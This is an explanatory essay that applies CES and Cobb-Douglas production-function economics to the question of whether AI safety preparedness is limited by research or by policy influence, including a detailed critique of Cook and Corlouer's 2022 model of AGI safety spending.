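# Is AI safety progress limited by its scarcest input? Research, policy influence and the elasticity of substitution

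## Production functions, and research and influence as inputs to AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people in the field research how to build such systems safely, while others try to get AI companies and the governments that regulate them to act on that research. Some economic models treat research and influence like labour and capital in a factory, as inputs that jointly produce an output and may or may not be able to substitute for each other.

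Whether research and influence can replace each other matters most when the two are out of balance. Suppose that safety researchers have thirty sound techniques, such as ways to monitor an AI agent or to test a model for dangerous skills before its release, but almost no say over whether companies use them. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay, describes the present in roughly these terms, saying that good practices exist but companies do not apply them and governments do not enforce them. A thirty-first technique may go unused like the others, or it may be so cheap that a company adopts it unasked, in which case research has substituted for influence. Expecting one outcome over the other means assuming something about how far research can replace influence, and the economics of production offers a way to write that assumption down.

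### Research, influence and preparedness

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) defines the two inputs for a model of how fast a philanthropic funder should spend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

*Research* is the ability to make AGI go well, given complete control over the system. The stock of research includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe models that the safety community controls and can deploy. For example, a published method for monitoring AI agents and an engineer who knows how to run it both count as research. *Influence* is the degree of control over the development of AGI. It can be soft, as when the head of an AI company trusts and listens to a safety researcher, or hard, as when a statute requires outside testing before release.

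In the definition of research, "complete control" does not include the power to delay deployment forever. If it did, anyone in control could succeed without any research by never switching the system on.

Research and influence overlap a little. An engineer inside an AI company adds to research through her skill and to influence through her colleagues, and a safe model that the community "controls" already has some control built into it. This overlap is probably tolerable when only two numbers describe a whole field.

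Research and influence together produce *preparedness*, which is how ready the world would be if AGI arrived now. Cook and Corlouer turn preparedness into a probability of success in a separate step.

Research and influence are both stocks, amounts that exist at a given moment. Yearly spending is a flow, which adds to a stock only gradually. A funder who moves this year's whole budget from research to influence changes both flows immediately but hardly changes the stocks by the end of the year. Stocks also decay. Methods designed for one generation of AI go out of date, and ties to one company lose their value when a rival overtakes it. Yearly spending is therefore poor evidence of which stock is larger.

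The stocks of research and influence also have no natural units. In the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer mostly count the time people have put in, give an expert's hour more weight than a novice's, and leave out work that is no longer useful. They call these units semi-arbitrary.

### From inputs to output

A production function is a rule that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Economists usually mean the maximum obtainable output, which sets aside waste and bad management. Here, the production function is whatever rule turns research (R) and influence (I) into preparedness (S).

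Two common measures describe the effect of a small increase in one input. The marginal product is the output gained from one more unit of the input. The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent rise in the input. Suppose a field has 100 units of research and a preparedness of 80, and one more unit of research, with influence unchanged, would raise preparedness to 80.4. The marginal product of research is 0.4. The extra unit is a 1 per cent rise in research and raises preparedness by 0.5 per cent, so the output elasticity is 0.5. Unlike the marginal product, the output elasticity does not depend on the units used to count research.

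On a graph with research on one axis and influence on the other, an isoquant is a curve joining all the combinations that give the same preparedness. Moving along it shows how much research the field would have to gain to make up for losing a little influence. This rate of substitution at any point equals the marginal product of influence divided by the marginal product of research. Normally, each further equal loss of influence takes more research to offset.

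The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research (R) and influence (I) can replace each other. It is the percentage change in the ratio R/I that goes with a one per cent change in the rate at which one input can replace the other, with output held constant. If σ is large, the mix of inputs can shift a long way before that rate worsens much. If σ is zero, extra research cannot make up for any loss of influence, or the reverse. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

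### The CES function and its special cases

In general σ can differ from point to point. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is the one that Cook and Corlouer use, and it keeps σ the same everywhere:

S = (γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The share parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on research. The substitution parameter ρ can take any value up to 1. Doubling both inputs doubles S.

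To see where σ comes from, divide the marginal product of influence by that of research. Most of the terms cancel, and the rate of exchange is

((1−γ)/γ) · (R/I)^(1−ρ)

A one per cent rise in R/I therefore raises the rate by (1−ρ) per cent. Turn this round, and a one per cent rise in the rate goes with a rise of 1/(1−ρ) per cent in R/I, so

σ = 1/(1−ρ)

at every mix of inputs. (Older papers often write the exponent as −ρ, which gives σ = 1/(1+ρ). The function is the same.)

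Three values of ρ give functions simple enough to have names of their own or to need none.

At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, S = γR + (1−γ)I. One unit of influence is worth (1−γ)/γ units of research whether influence is plentiful or scarce, so the elasticity of substitution σ is infinite.

The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it contains 1/ρ, but it has a limit as ρ approaches 0. The logarithm of S is log(γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ) divided by ρ, and both the numerator and the denominator go to zero. Differentiating each with respect to ρ (L'Hôpital's rule) gives the limit γ log R + (1−γ) log I. Exponentiating this gives the Cobb-Douglas function, S = R^γ · I^(1−γ), with σ = 1. Its exponents are its output elasticities, so with γ = 0.6, one per cent more research raises preparedness by about 0.6 per cent, whatever the mix of research and influence.

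As ρ falls towards minus infinity, S approaches the smaller input. If influence is smaller, factoring it out of the bracket gives S = I · (γ(R/I)^ρ + 1−γ)^(1/ρ). Since R/I is above 1, (R/I)^ρ goes to 0. The remaining (1−γ)^(1/ρ) goes to 1, so S goes to I. Similarly, if research is smaller, S goes to R. This limit is the Leontief function, S = min(R, I), and its σ is 0. The textbook example is a car, which needs four tyres and one steering wheel, so extra tyres alone don't produce more cars.

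A hypothetical example shows the differences. If the inputs have equal weight (γ = ½) and start at 100 units each, S is 100 under every version. If influence then falls to 80, returning S to 100 requires research to rise to 120 under the weighted sum, 125 under Cobb-Douglas and about 133 with ρ = −1. Under Leontief, no increase in research can return S to 100.

The table applies the same functions, again with equal weights, to the field with many techniques and little influence. The field starts with 100 units of research and 25 of influence, and then its research doubles.

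| ρ | σ | Function | S at R = 100, I = 25 | S at R = 200, I = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | weighted sum | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | CES | 56.3 | 91.6 |
| → 0 | 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 50 | 70.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | CES | 40 | 44.4 |
| → −∞ | 0 | Leontief | 25 | 25 |

The same doubling of research adds 50 points of preparedness in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. It also helps in the three rows between, but the stocks alone are not enough to predict by how much.

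If ρ is above zero, enough of one input can make up for a complete lack of the other. With ρ = 0.5 and equal weights, for example, 100 units of research and no influence give a preparedness of 25, and 400 units give 100. If ρ is zero or below, preparedness is zero whenever either input is missing, so someone who believes that influence is strictly necessary has to choose a value in that range. The forum version puts the dividing line in the wrong place, because it advises users to consider setting ρ = 1 if they think that AGI could go well with lots of research and zero influence, or the reverse, and to set it lower otherwise.

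The share parameter γ needs similar care, because its value depends on the units used to measure the inputs. Suppose γ = 1/2 in the weighted sum when research is measured in researcher-years. If the same research is measured in researcher-months, each unit is a twelfth of the size and should get a twelfth of the weight of a unit of influence. For the two weights to add up to one, γ then has to drop to 1/13, even though nothing about the field has changed. Cook and Corlouer accept that, for this reason, γ cannot be derived from first principles, and they recommend trying values and looking at the resulting graphs.

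Cobb-Douglas avoids this problem because changing the units only rescales S and leaves the exponents unchanged. Leontief is the most affected. The forum version describes the limit as a bottleneck in whichever stock is smallest "weighted by γ", but the derivation above shows that γ drops out of the formula as written. The function therefore compares the raw counts of R and I, which makes sense only if the units are chosen so that equal counts represent a balanced field.

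Economists have argued about how to measure capital. In 1953 Joan Robinson complained that students learn to write output as a function of labour and capital and move on before they think to ask what units capital is measured in. Policy influence is even harder to measure, because a minister's trust, unlike a machine, has no price.

### Where the functions came from

The Cobb-Douglas function began as curve-fitting. Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled that in the spring of 1927 he charted output, employment and fixed capital in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922, and noticed that the output curve lay about a quarter to a third of the way from the labour curve to the capital curve. He asked the mathematician Charles Cobb for a function to match, and Cobb proposed one that the English economist Philip Wicksteed had set down more than thirty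 years earlier. They required the exponents to add up to one, and the fit gave about 0.75 for labour, leaving 0.25 for capital. Labour's exponent was close to its actual share of value added in manufacturing, which was 74.1 per cent in their figures for 1909–19. Their paper came out in 1928. John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in 1932, and Robinson independently arrived at an equivalent definition in 1933. The general constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is usually credited to Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, and Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, dates its introduction to their 1961 paper. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, wrote more cautiously that they "first popularized" it, and a contributor to *Study week on the econometric approach to development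 planning* credits Pitchford alongside them.

The idea that the scarcest input decides the outcome comes from farming. Liebig's law of the minimum holds that a plant's growth is set by the nutrient in shortest supply relative to the plant's needs, however much there is of everything else. A field short of phosphorus gains nothing from more nitrogen. Carl Sprengel, a German agronomist, stated the principle in the 1820s, and the chemist Justus von Liebig later made it famous. Agronomists have since tested it statistically. Mathematically, it is the Leontief function, with each nutrient measured relative to what the crop requires.

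## Scarce inputs and binding inputs under CES and Cobb-Douglas

Suppose influence is scarce and research is plentiful. Someone who says that influence therefore limits progress could mean any of four things, and in the CES function each is true for a different range of σ. The table gives these ranges when research and influence have equal weights (γ = ½).

| What "influence limits preparedness" could mean | When it is true |
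|---|---|
| One more unit of influence adds more than one more unit of research | σ is finite |
| One per cent more influence adds more than one per cent more research | σ is below 1 |
| The present stock of influence puts a ceiling on preparedness, and no amount of research can lift it | σ is below 1 |
| Preparedness would be zero without any influence | σ is 1 or less |

If σ is 2, only the claim in the top row is true, whereas all four are true under Leontief. Two people could therefore agree about the stocks of research and influence, and about σ, but still disagree about whether influence "limits" anything.

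All of this assumes that a field is balanced when it has equal units of research and influence, so 10 units of influence are scarce beside 100 units of research. That assumption matters a good deal, but it makes the algebra easier to follow.

### Per unit and per cent

In the CES function the two marginal products are MP_R = γ(S/R)^(1−ρ) and MP_I = (1−γ)(S/I)^(1−ρ). Their ratio is the rate of exchange that gave σ:

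MP_I / MP_R = ((1−γ)/γ) · (R/I)^(1−ρ)

With equal weights, the fraction in front is 1. If research is the larger stock, R/I is above 1, so the whole ratio is above 1 whenever the exponent 1−ρ is positive. The exponent reaches zero only at ρ = 1, where σ is infinite, so the scarcer input has the higher marginal product at every finite σ.

This is a weak claim. Joan Robinson pointed out in 1933, in a passage quoted in HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, that assuming diminishing marginal productivity means assuming that σ is not infinite. Anyone who thinks the thousandth safety researcher would add less than the hundredth, with influence unchanged, has already accepted the claim.

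A single unit is also a much bigger step for a small stock than for a large one. In a field with 100 units of research and 10 of influence, one more unit is 1 per cent of the research but 10 per cent of the influence. The output elasticity compares equal percentage steps instead. It equals the marginal product times the input, divided by output, which works out at ε_R = γ(R/S)^ρ for research and ε_I = (1−γ)(I/S)^ρ for influence. The two add up to one, because one per cent more of both inputs gives one per cent more preparedness. Their ratio is

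ε_I / ε_R = ((1−γ)/γ) · (I/R)^ρ

If influence is scarcer than research, I/R is below 1, and raising it to a negative power gives a number above 1. So with equal weights, influence has the higher output elasticity when ρ is negative (σ below 1). When ρ is positive, research has the higher elasticity, even though it is the abundant input.

The two ratios differ by a factor of I/R, so with ten times as much research as influence, one unit of influence has to be worth more than ten units of research before one per cent more influence is worth more than one per cent more research. With equal weights, one unit of influence is worth 10^(1/σ) units of research, which is about 3.2 at σ = 2, exactly 10 at σ = 1 and 100 at σ = 0.5. Scarcity always makes a unit more valuable, but if σ is above 1, the increase is too small to offset how few units there are.

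Under Cobb-Douglas the two effects cancel, so the output elasticities stay at γ and 1−γ whatever the mix of inputs. A modeller who chooses Cobb-Douglas therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that growing scarcity cannot make influence more important in percentage terms. That importance depends only on the weight γ, which the modeller also chooses.

Economists use the same ratio to study how national income is divided between wages and profits. If markets pay each input its marginal product, an input's share of income equals its output elasticity. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *The Normalized CES Production Function*, show that when capital grows faster than labour, capital's share relative to labour's rises if σ is above 1, falls if σ is below 1, and stays constant under Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the fall in capital's return outweighs the growth in its quantity. Research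 would likewise become less important relative to influence if σ were below 1 and research grew while influence did not.

Unequal weights can overturn these results. Influence has the higher marginal product only if R/I is greater than (γ/(1−γ))^σ. Suppose γ = 0.8, so that research has four times the weight of influence. At σ = 2 the threshold is 16, so a field with ten times more research than influence would still gain more from another unit of research. At σ = 1 the threshold is 4, and the same field would gain more from another unit of influence. With the same weights and stocks, research still has the higher output elasticity at ρ = −0.5, where σ is two-thirds and the inputs are gross complements. Influence has the higher output elasticity only when ρ is below about −0.6. So even if σ is below 1 and influence is scarce, concluding that influence matters more in percentage terms also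 requires an assumption about the weights.

### Ceilings and essential inputs

To see whether a fixed amount of influence caps preparedness, hold I constant and let R grow without limit. If ρ is negative, R^ρ shrinks towards zero and the research term disappears from the CES formula. What remains is

S → (1−γ)^(1/ρ) · I

With equal weights and ρ = −1, the ceiling is twice the stock of influence. Under Leontief, it equals the stock of influence. If ρ is positive, R^ρ grows without limit, and so does S. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling either, because R^γ also grows without limit, although slowly. A ceiling therefore exists only if σ is below 1.

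How far away the ceiling is depends on ρ. Suppose again that the field has 100 units of research and 10 of influence, with equal weights. At ρ = −1, preparedness is 18.2 and the ceiling is 20, so the field already has 91 per cent of the preparedness it could reach by adding research alone. At ρ = −0.1, where σ is 0.91, preparedness is 29.6 and the ceiling is 10,240. Reaching half that ceiling would take nearly thirty billion times as much research, so the ceiling should not worry anyone deciding what to fund.

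When σ is close to 1, it hardly matters whether it is above or below 1. If research grows a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000 units, while influence stays at 10, preparedness reaches about 176 at ρ = −0.1, 316 under Cobb-Douglas and 568 at ρ = 0.1. Preparedness rises substantially in all three cases. The argument that research is pointless without more influence holds only if σ is well below 1 or the field is already very lopsided.

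Research also puts a ceiling on preparedness. At ρ = −1, with 100 units of research, preparedness cannot exceed 200, however much influence there is. Whether a ceiling exists depends on σ, and either both inputs set one or neither does. Influence stands out in this example because the ceiling it sets is ten times lower and the field has almost reached it.

Likewise, both inputs are essential if σ is 1 or less, and neither is if σ is above 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, where σ is exactly 1, influence is essential but imposes no ceiling on preparedness. With equal weights and only a tenth of a unit of influence, 1,000 units of research give a preparedness of 10, and 100,000 units give 100. Preparedness keeps rising, though it takes 100 times as much research to raise it tenfold. "No technique helps if nobody uses it" applies when influence is zero. It doesn't follow that more techniques are useless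 when influence is merely low, as it is in a world where some companies test their models before release and others don't. That conclusion also requires σ to be below 1 and the ceiling to be close.

### A field with ten times as much research as influence

The next table compares the four claims for 100 units of research and 10 of influence, with equal weights. The fourth column shows how many units of research one more unit of influence is worth.

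| ρ | σ | S | Research per unit of influence | Output elasticity of influence | Ceiling while I = 10 | S if I = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 55 | 1 | 0.09 | none | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 38.4 | 5 | 0.33 | none | 9.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 10 | 0.5 | none | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 18.2 | 100 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| −∞ | 0 | 10 | unlimited | 1 | 10 | 0 |

In the row for ρ = 0.3, only one of the first two claims holds. One more unit of influence adds about 1.28 points of preparedness and one more unit of research adds about 0.26, so a unit of influence is worth five units of research. But one per cent more influence is only a tenth of a unit, worth 0.13 points, while one per cent more research is a whole unit, worth 0.26 points, or twice as much. An advocate of policy work could correctly cite the per-unit comparison, and an advocate of research could correctly cite the percentage comparison.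 A funder would also want to know what a unit of each costs.

At ρ = −1, both comparisons favor influence. Doubling research raises preparedness from 18.2 to 19.0, while doubling influence raises it to 33.3. A single extra unit of influence, with research unchanged, raises preparedness to 19.8, almost as high as unlimited research would. People who call political will the bottleneck have roughly this case in mind. The result is more extreme under Leontief, where additional research adds nothing until influence has grown tenfold.

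The growth rate of preparedness is the average of the growth rates of research and influence, weighted by their output elasticities. Suppose that research grows by 20 per cent a year and influence does not grow. In the first year preparedness rises by about 13 per cent at ρ = 0.3, by 9.5 per cent under Cobb-Douglas, and by 1.5 per cent at ρ = −1. In later years, the elasticity of research at ρ = 0.3 climbs towards 1, and preparedness ends up growing almost as fast as research. Under Cobb-Douglas, preparedness keeps growing at 9.5 per cent a year. At ρ = −1, the elasticity of research falls towards zero, and growth slows towards zero as preparedness approaches the ceiling.

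Preparedness falls steadily down the table, although the stocks are the same in every row, because the CES function is a kind of average that depends on ρ. At ρ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean of research and influence, at ρ = 0 the geometric mean, at ρ = −1 the harmonic mean, and as ρ approaches −∞ it becomes the smaller of the two. An old theorem, which Klump and colleagues trace through the economic literature, holds that such an average rises with ρ unless all the numbers are equal, in which case ρ makes no difference. Poor substitutability therefore greatly reduces preparedness only when research and influence are far out of balance.

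Much therefore depends on whether the field in the table really is lopsided, and the only evidence for that so far is the difference between the figures 100 and 10.

### In what units is influence scarce?

Suppose we count influence in tenths of the old unit. The field then has 100 units of research and 100 of influence, although its actual influence has not changed. If γ stays at ½, S is now 100 in every row of the table, and the output elasticity of influence is 0.5 in every row except the Leontief one. The Leontief bottleneck also disappears, and influence now limits preparedness no more than research does.

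Under Cobb-Douglas, the recount only rescales S, here from 31.6 to 100, and the elasticities stay at 0.5. In the other rows, it also changes the function's shape.

The true output elasticity of influence can't depend on the units used to count influence. In the example, changing the units changed the claim about the world that "γ = ½" expresses. A careful modeller would adjust the function to keep that claim the same. At ρ = −1, this means lowering the weight on research from 1/2 to 1/11 and multiplying the result by 2/11, which brings S back to 18.2 and the elasticity of influence back to 0.91. Under Leontief, where γ has no effect, the modeller has to write min(R, I/10) instead. These adjustments are easy when the modeller knows and trusts the old units, but research and influence have no old units to go back to.

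The problem is well known in economics, though textbooks tend to skip it. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, gives the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold for every month of skilled labour. Gold costs $40 a gram and labour $4,000 a month, so the goldsmith spends half the budget on each. Under Cobb-Douglas, the share parameter of gold is also a half. At ρ = ½, it is 1/11 if the goldsmith weighs the gold in grams and 100/101 if he weighs it in tonnes. At ρ = −1, the values are 100/101 and 1/10,001. Embrey proves that outside the Cobb-Douglas case, one can move the share parameter to any value between 0 and 1 by changing the units of one input.

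The ranking also flips with ρ. At ρ = ½, gold seems unimportant when measured in grams and all-important when measured in tonnes, while at ρ = −1 the reverse is true. Somebody who asked AI safety experts for "the relative importance of research and influence" and used the average answer as γ in a CES function would have the same problem, because the answer has no fixed meaning until the experts know the units and the value of ρ.

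Of the three main parameters of the CES function, which are its scale, its share parameter and σ, only σ is a pure number. The values of the other two depend on the units used to measure output, labour and capital. Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, compare such parameters to the constant G in Newton's law of gravitation, whose value depends on whether one measures in metres and kilograms or in feet and pounds. Physicists can work with such a constant because they always state their units. Cantore and Levine complain that macroeconomists often don't, and that neither theory nor data can then determine the share parameter.

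The choice of units is unusually open for influence. One could count the companies whose leaders take advice from safety researchers, the officials working on AI regulation, or the share of advanced AI development that is subject to outside testing. That share can never exceed 1. If research is counted in researcher-years, influence measured as this share will look scarcer than research whenever the field has more than one researcher, and an unadjusted Leontief function will make influence the binding input solely because of the units chosen.

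The same worry applies to Cook and Corlouer's claim that the safety community already has much more research than influence after adjusting for importance. They acknowledge that this follows from their choice of inputs. The claim may well be right, but their model assumes it, so the model's recommendation to spend heavily on influence when the two are poor substitutes isn't independent support for it. Adjusting for importance doesn't necessarily solve the units problem either. If it means multiplying each stock by its weight in the CES function, the comparison of γR with (1−γ)I still depends on the units unless ρ = 1, even if the modeller adjusts γ for each change of units. With γ adjusted in this way, the comparison of γR^ρ with (1−γ)I^ρ doesn't depend on the units, and the ratio of those two terms is the ratio of the output elasticities.

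### The normalised CES function

The standard remedy is normalisation. Klump and colleagues describe it as fixing baseline values for the variables. The modeller picks a benchmark, a mix of R₀ units of research and I₀ units of influence that gives a preparedness of S₀, and then measures everything relative to it:

S = S₀ · (π(R/R₀)^ρ + (1−π)(I/I₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If the units of influence shrink by a factor of ten, both I and I₀ grow by a factor of ten and their ratio stays the same. The new weight π has a fixed meaning too. It is the output elasticity of research at the benchmark, whatever the value of ρ. In the goldsmith's case, with the actual mix of gold and labour as the benchmark, the weight on gold is a half in grams, in tonnes and at every ρ for which the parameter means anything. (Embrey's general formula for the output elasticity contains an extra factor for overall productivity. That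 looks like a slip, since a constant that multiplies output cannot affect a percentage change in it.)

Scarcity now has a definition. Influence is the scarcer input if I/I₀ is smaller than R/R₀, in other words if the field has less influence relative to research than it would have at the benchmark. The ratio of the output elasticities becomes

ε_I / ε_R = ((1−π)/π) · ((I/I₀)/(R/R₀))^ρ

and, with equal weights at the benchmark, the scarcer input again has the higher elasticity only if σ is below 1. The ceiling that influence sets is S₀(1−π)^(1/ρ) · I/I₀, which also exists only if σ is below 1. The rule for essential inputs doesn't change at all.

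Olivier de La Grandville introduced the normalised function in 1989 to study whether a country grows richer if capital can replace labour more easily. Common sense suggests that it does, because easier substitution delays diminishing returns, but when Harbrecht tried to prove it in 1975, he got the opposite result. According to Klump and colleagues, this happened because he had not normalised his function, so each time he changed σ he also unintentionally changed the economy's efficiency and the weights on capital and labour. *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution* (de La Grandville and Klump, 2000) formally proved that easier substitution does make a country richer. Normalisation mistakes can also distort the size of an effect. In one standard growth model, σ has twice as much influence on how fast an economy approaches its long-run path once the modeller normalises the function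 sensibly.

A funder who varies "substitutability" in a model of AI safety spending is doing what Harbrecht did. If the model has no explicit benchmark, this changes how easily research replaces influence, but it also changes the model's values for how prepared the field is and how much each input matters today. The same thing happens in the worked table, where going from ρ = 1 to ρ = −1 cuts present preparedness from 55 to 18.2, although nobody has revised their estimate of it.

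Embrey and Klump et al. both point out that every CES function without an explicit benchmark has a hidden one, at one unit of each input. Because the function has constant returns to scale, this makes any mix with equal counts the reference, such as 100 units of research and 100 of influence. Embrey concludes that normalising adds no assumption and removes the assumption that the hidden benchmark is the right one.

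### What a benchmark assumes

Under CES, two analysts who agree on the stocks and on σ can still disagree about which input is binding if they choose different benchmarks. Suppose both think that the field has 100 units of research and 10 of influence, that ρ is −1, and that research and influence matter equally at a balanced mix. The first thinks a balanced field has five units of research per unit of influence, and takes 50 and 10 as the benchmark. Research is then at twice its benchmark level and influence is at its benchmark, so the output elasticity of influence is 0.67 and influence is the binding input. The second thinks a balanced field has twenty units of research per unit of influence, and takes 200 and 10. Research is then at half its benchmark level, so the elasticity of influence is 0.33 and research is the binding input. Under Cobb-Douglas, both would get 0.5 and might never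 discover that they disagreed.

Economists usually take the benchmark from data or theory, using the average over a sample, the starting point of a simulation, or the long-run state towards which the modelled economy tends. Klump and colleagues note that a full benchmark needs three facts. For a national economy, these are capital per worker, output per worker, and the rate at which capital and labour can replace each other at that point. If markets are competitive, economists can infer this rate from wages and the cost of capital. AI safety has no such prices, because nobody sells preparedness and so nobody pays for research and influence according to what they add to it. A modeller therefore has to judge the rate at which research and influence can replace each other.

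Considering the extreme case can discipline that judgement. Klump and colleagues explain that the benchmark mix is the one that would be efficient if the two inputs could not replace each other at all. A growth theorist can ask how many machines a given workforce could operate with none standing idle. For AI safety, the corresponding question is how much influence it would take for every sound technique in the existing stock of research to be used and every willing company to have one to adopt. If there were thirty techniques and two companies applied most of them, that would suggest influence was closer to the required level than if every company ignored them. This is still guesswork, but it concerns something in the world, unlike a comparison of researcher-years with policy-years.

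Although a benchmark from the past is easier to find, it is harder to interpret. If the benchmark is the stocks of research and influence in 2022, for example, "influence is scarce" means that influence has grown less than research since then. That would show a shortage only if the field was balanced in 2022. If the field had far too much influence for its research at the time, slower growth in influence would have reduced the imbalance.

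One can also take the present as the benchmark. R/R₀ and I/I₀ are then both 1, and the output elasticity of research is π for every σ above zero. (Leontief is an exception, because at its balanced point an increase in one input alone adds nothing.) The modeller therefore has to judge directly what one per cent more research and one per cent more influence would achieve now. In the worked table, the elasticity of influence ran from 0.09 to 1 depending on σ because the weights were fixed at an equal-count mix, far from where the field was, and σ determined how the elasticity changed between that mix and the field's actual one.

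If π is ½ today and research doubles while influence stays the same, preparedness rises by 50 per cent at ρ = 1, by 44 per cent at ρ = 0.3, by 41 per cent under Cobb-Douglas and by 33 per cent at ρ = −1. These results are fairly close, and only Leontief, which gives no gain at all, is clearly different. If research grows tenfold, preparedness rises to 5.5, 3.8, 3.2 and 1.8 times its present level, and the choice of function matters more than anything else in the model. A funder deciding on a modest change to this year's budget could therefore manage with a good estimate of π and a rough idea of σ, but someone planning for a large expansion of mainly one input would need a more precise estimate of σ.

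Both approaches describe the same family of functions, so we can translate between them. At ρ = −1, we can describe the field in the worked table either by giving the inputs equal weights at equal counts, or by taking the present mix as the benchmark and setting π to 0.09. In that case, saying that influence is ten times scarcer than it should be is equivalent to saying that one per cent more research would now add less than a tenth of a per cent to preparedness. The second version is easier to argue about, because someone who knows the field could have a view on how much more research would add.

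Even in a normalised function, per-unit comparisons depend on the choice of units. If one unit of influence is worth five units of research, a unit of influence one-tenth the size is worth half a unit of research. Influence will always have the higher marginal product if its units are big enough. A per-unit comparison is useful only when the two units have something in common outside the model, most obviously their cost.

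## A model that combines research and influence

Money buys both research and influence, so a model that includes spending can compare the two by what they cost. Cook and Corlouer built one in 2022 for a philanthropic funder that must decide how much of its AI safety endowment to spend each year and how to divide that spending between research and influence. A notebook that anyone can run calculates the best spending schedule from the user's own guesses.

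### From money to a probability of success

A single funder controls all the money that the AI safety community has set aside. The capital M earns interest at a rate r, and the funder spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence, so capital changes by

dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

Spending feeds the two stocks:

dR/dt = x_R^η_R · R^α_R + λ_R·R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c(t) + λ_I·I

The first term on the right is the amount that the year's spending adds to the stock. An exponent η below 1 means diminishing returns, so doubling the budget adds less than twice as much. The exponent α describes how the existing stock affects the cost of adding more. Research gets cheaper (α above zero) if the field splits into problems that many people can work on at once, and more expensive (α below zero) if progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Influence has an extra factor,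 c(t), which falls as other groups compete for the attention of the same AI developers.

The last term describes how a stock changes when nobody adds to it. The stock decays if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Cook and Corlouer use this convention in their text and in their research equation, but their influence equation subtracts the term. With their value of −0.25, influence would grow by 28 per cent a year with nobody working on it, although they intend it to decay.

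The CES function turns the two stocks into preparedness S, and a logistic curve turns preparedness into the probability Q that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness at which success has even odds, and each further unit of preparedness multiplies the odds by e^l. (The version on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Cook worked, prints only the denominator. That is always greater than 1 and can't be a probability. The forum version has the whole fraction.)

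Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder averages over dates. If p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, the funder maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

The discount rate d is 2 per cent a year, so a success in 2100 counts for 21 per cent as much as one in 2022. The discount accounts for the chance that another catastrophe, or anything else, will make the work irrelevant.

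Under the best schedule, the last dollar is worth the same whether it is spent on research or influence or saved. The equations can't be solved analytically, so the notebook searches for a solution numerically and may not find the best one.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a warning period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and spends part of the remaining capital on last-minute work. The main results don't include it.

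### The guesses behind the numbers

The model has about forty free parameters. The published values are Cook's, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each value, and only five on some.

| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to spending, η | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 | 0.3 |
| Change without spending, λ | −0.03 | −0.25 |
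| Half-life | 23 years | 2.8 years |
| Total spending by 2022 | $198m since 2005 | $167m since 2015 |
| Stock in 2022, by calculation | about 26 | about 7.5 |

With these exponents, doubling a year's budget adds 23 per cent more research or 15 per cent more influence than the original budget would. Cook gives influence the lower exponent because its costs vary so widely. Employing someone to build the AI safety community costs around $100,000 a year, while investing in an AI company to influence its decisions may cost around $100 million.

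He sets α at 0.3 for influence because trust tends to bring more trust and access, though he acknowledges that a group seen gathering power could also arouse suspicion. In the long run, this choice nearly cancels the difference in returns between influence and research. If a funder permanently doubles the yearly budget, the stock of influence eventually settles 22 per cent higher and that of research 23 per cent higher.

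Influence decays quickly because the companies it is tied to can lose ground and new ones can appear. For research, Cook guesses that 1 to 30 per cent of existing work on large language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. He spreads this loss over 38 years, although 2050 was 28 years away. Over 28 years, his range gives a λ between −0.16 and −0.04, so the −0.03 he chose treats research as more durable than he seems to believe it is.

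The competition factor c(t) starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and eventually reaches 0.02. Cook and Corlouer describe this as influence becoming fifty times more expensive. The same yearly budget does then buy a fiftieth of the influence, but returns to spending diminish so steeply that buying the original amount in a year would take 50⁵ times the budget, or over 300 million times. Even at 0.6, it would take thirteen times the budget. The assumption in effect rules out buying much influence later in the century.

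The last two rows of the table are about history. Cook sorted the AI grants of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence. He assumed that these grants made up two-thirds of all spending in the field, and that research spending had grown by 25 per cent a year and influence spending by 40 per cent. Putting these figures into the growth equations by hand, with money in millions of dollars, gives roughly 26 units of research and 7.5 of influence. Influence is scarcer mainly because spending on it started ten years later and most of what the early spending bought has already decayed.

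### Does ρ = 0.3 make influence necessary?

Cook sets the share parameter γ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.3, so σ is about 1.43 and the inputs are gross substitutes. He chose these values because he thinks the problem is mainly technical but "in practise cannot be solved without influencing AI developers".

In the formula, however, research can make up for having no influence. Without influence, preparedness is the stock of research multiplied by γ^(1/ρ), which is 0.6^3.33, or 18 per cent. A field with no influence therefore needs five and a half times as much research as a field with equal amounts of both to be equally prepared.

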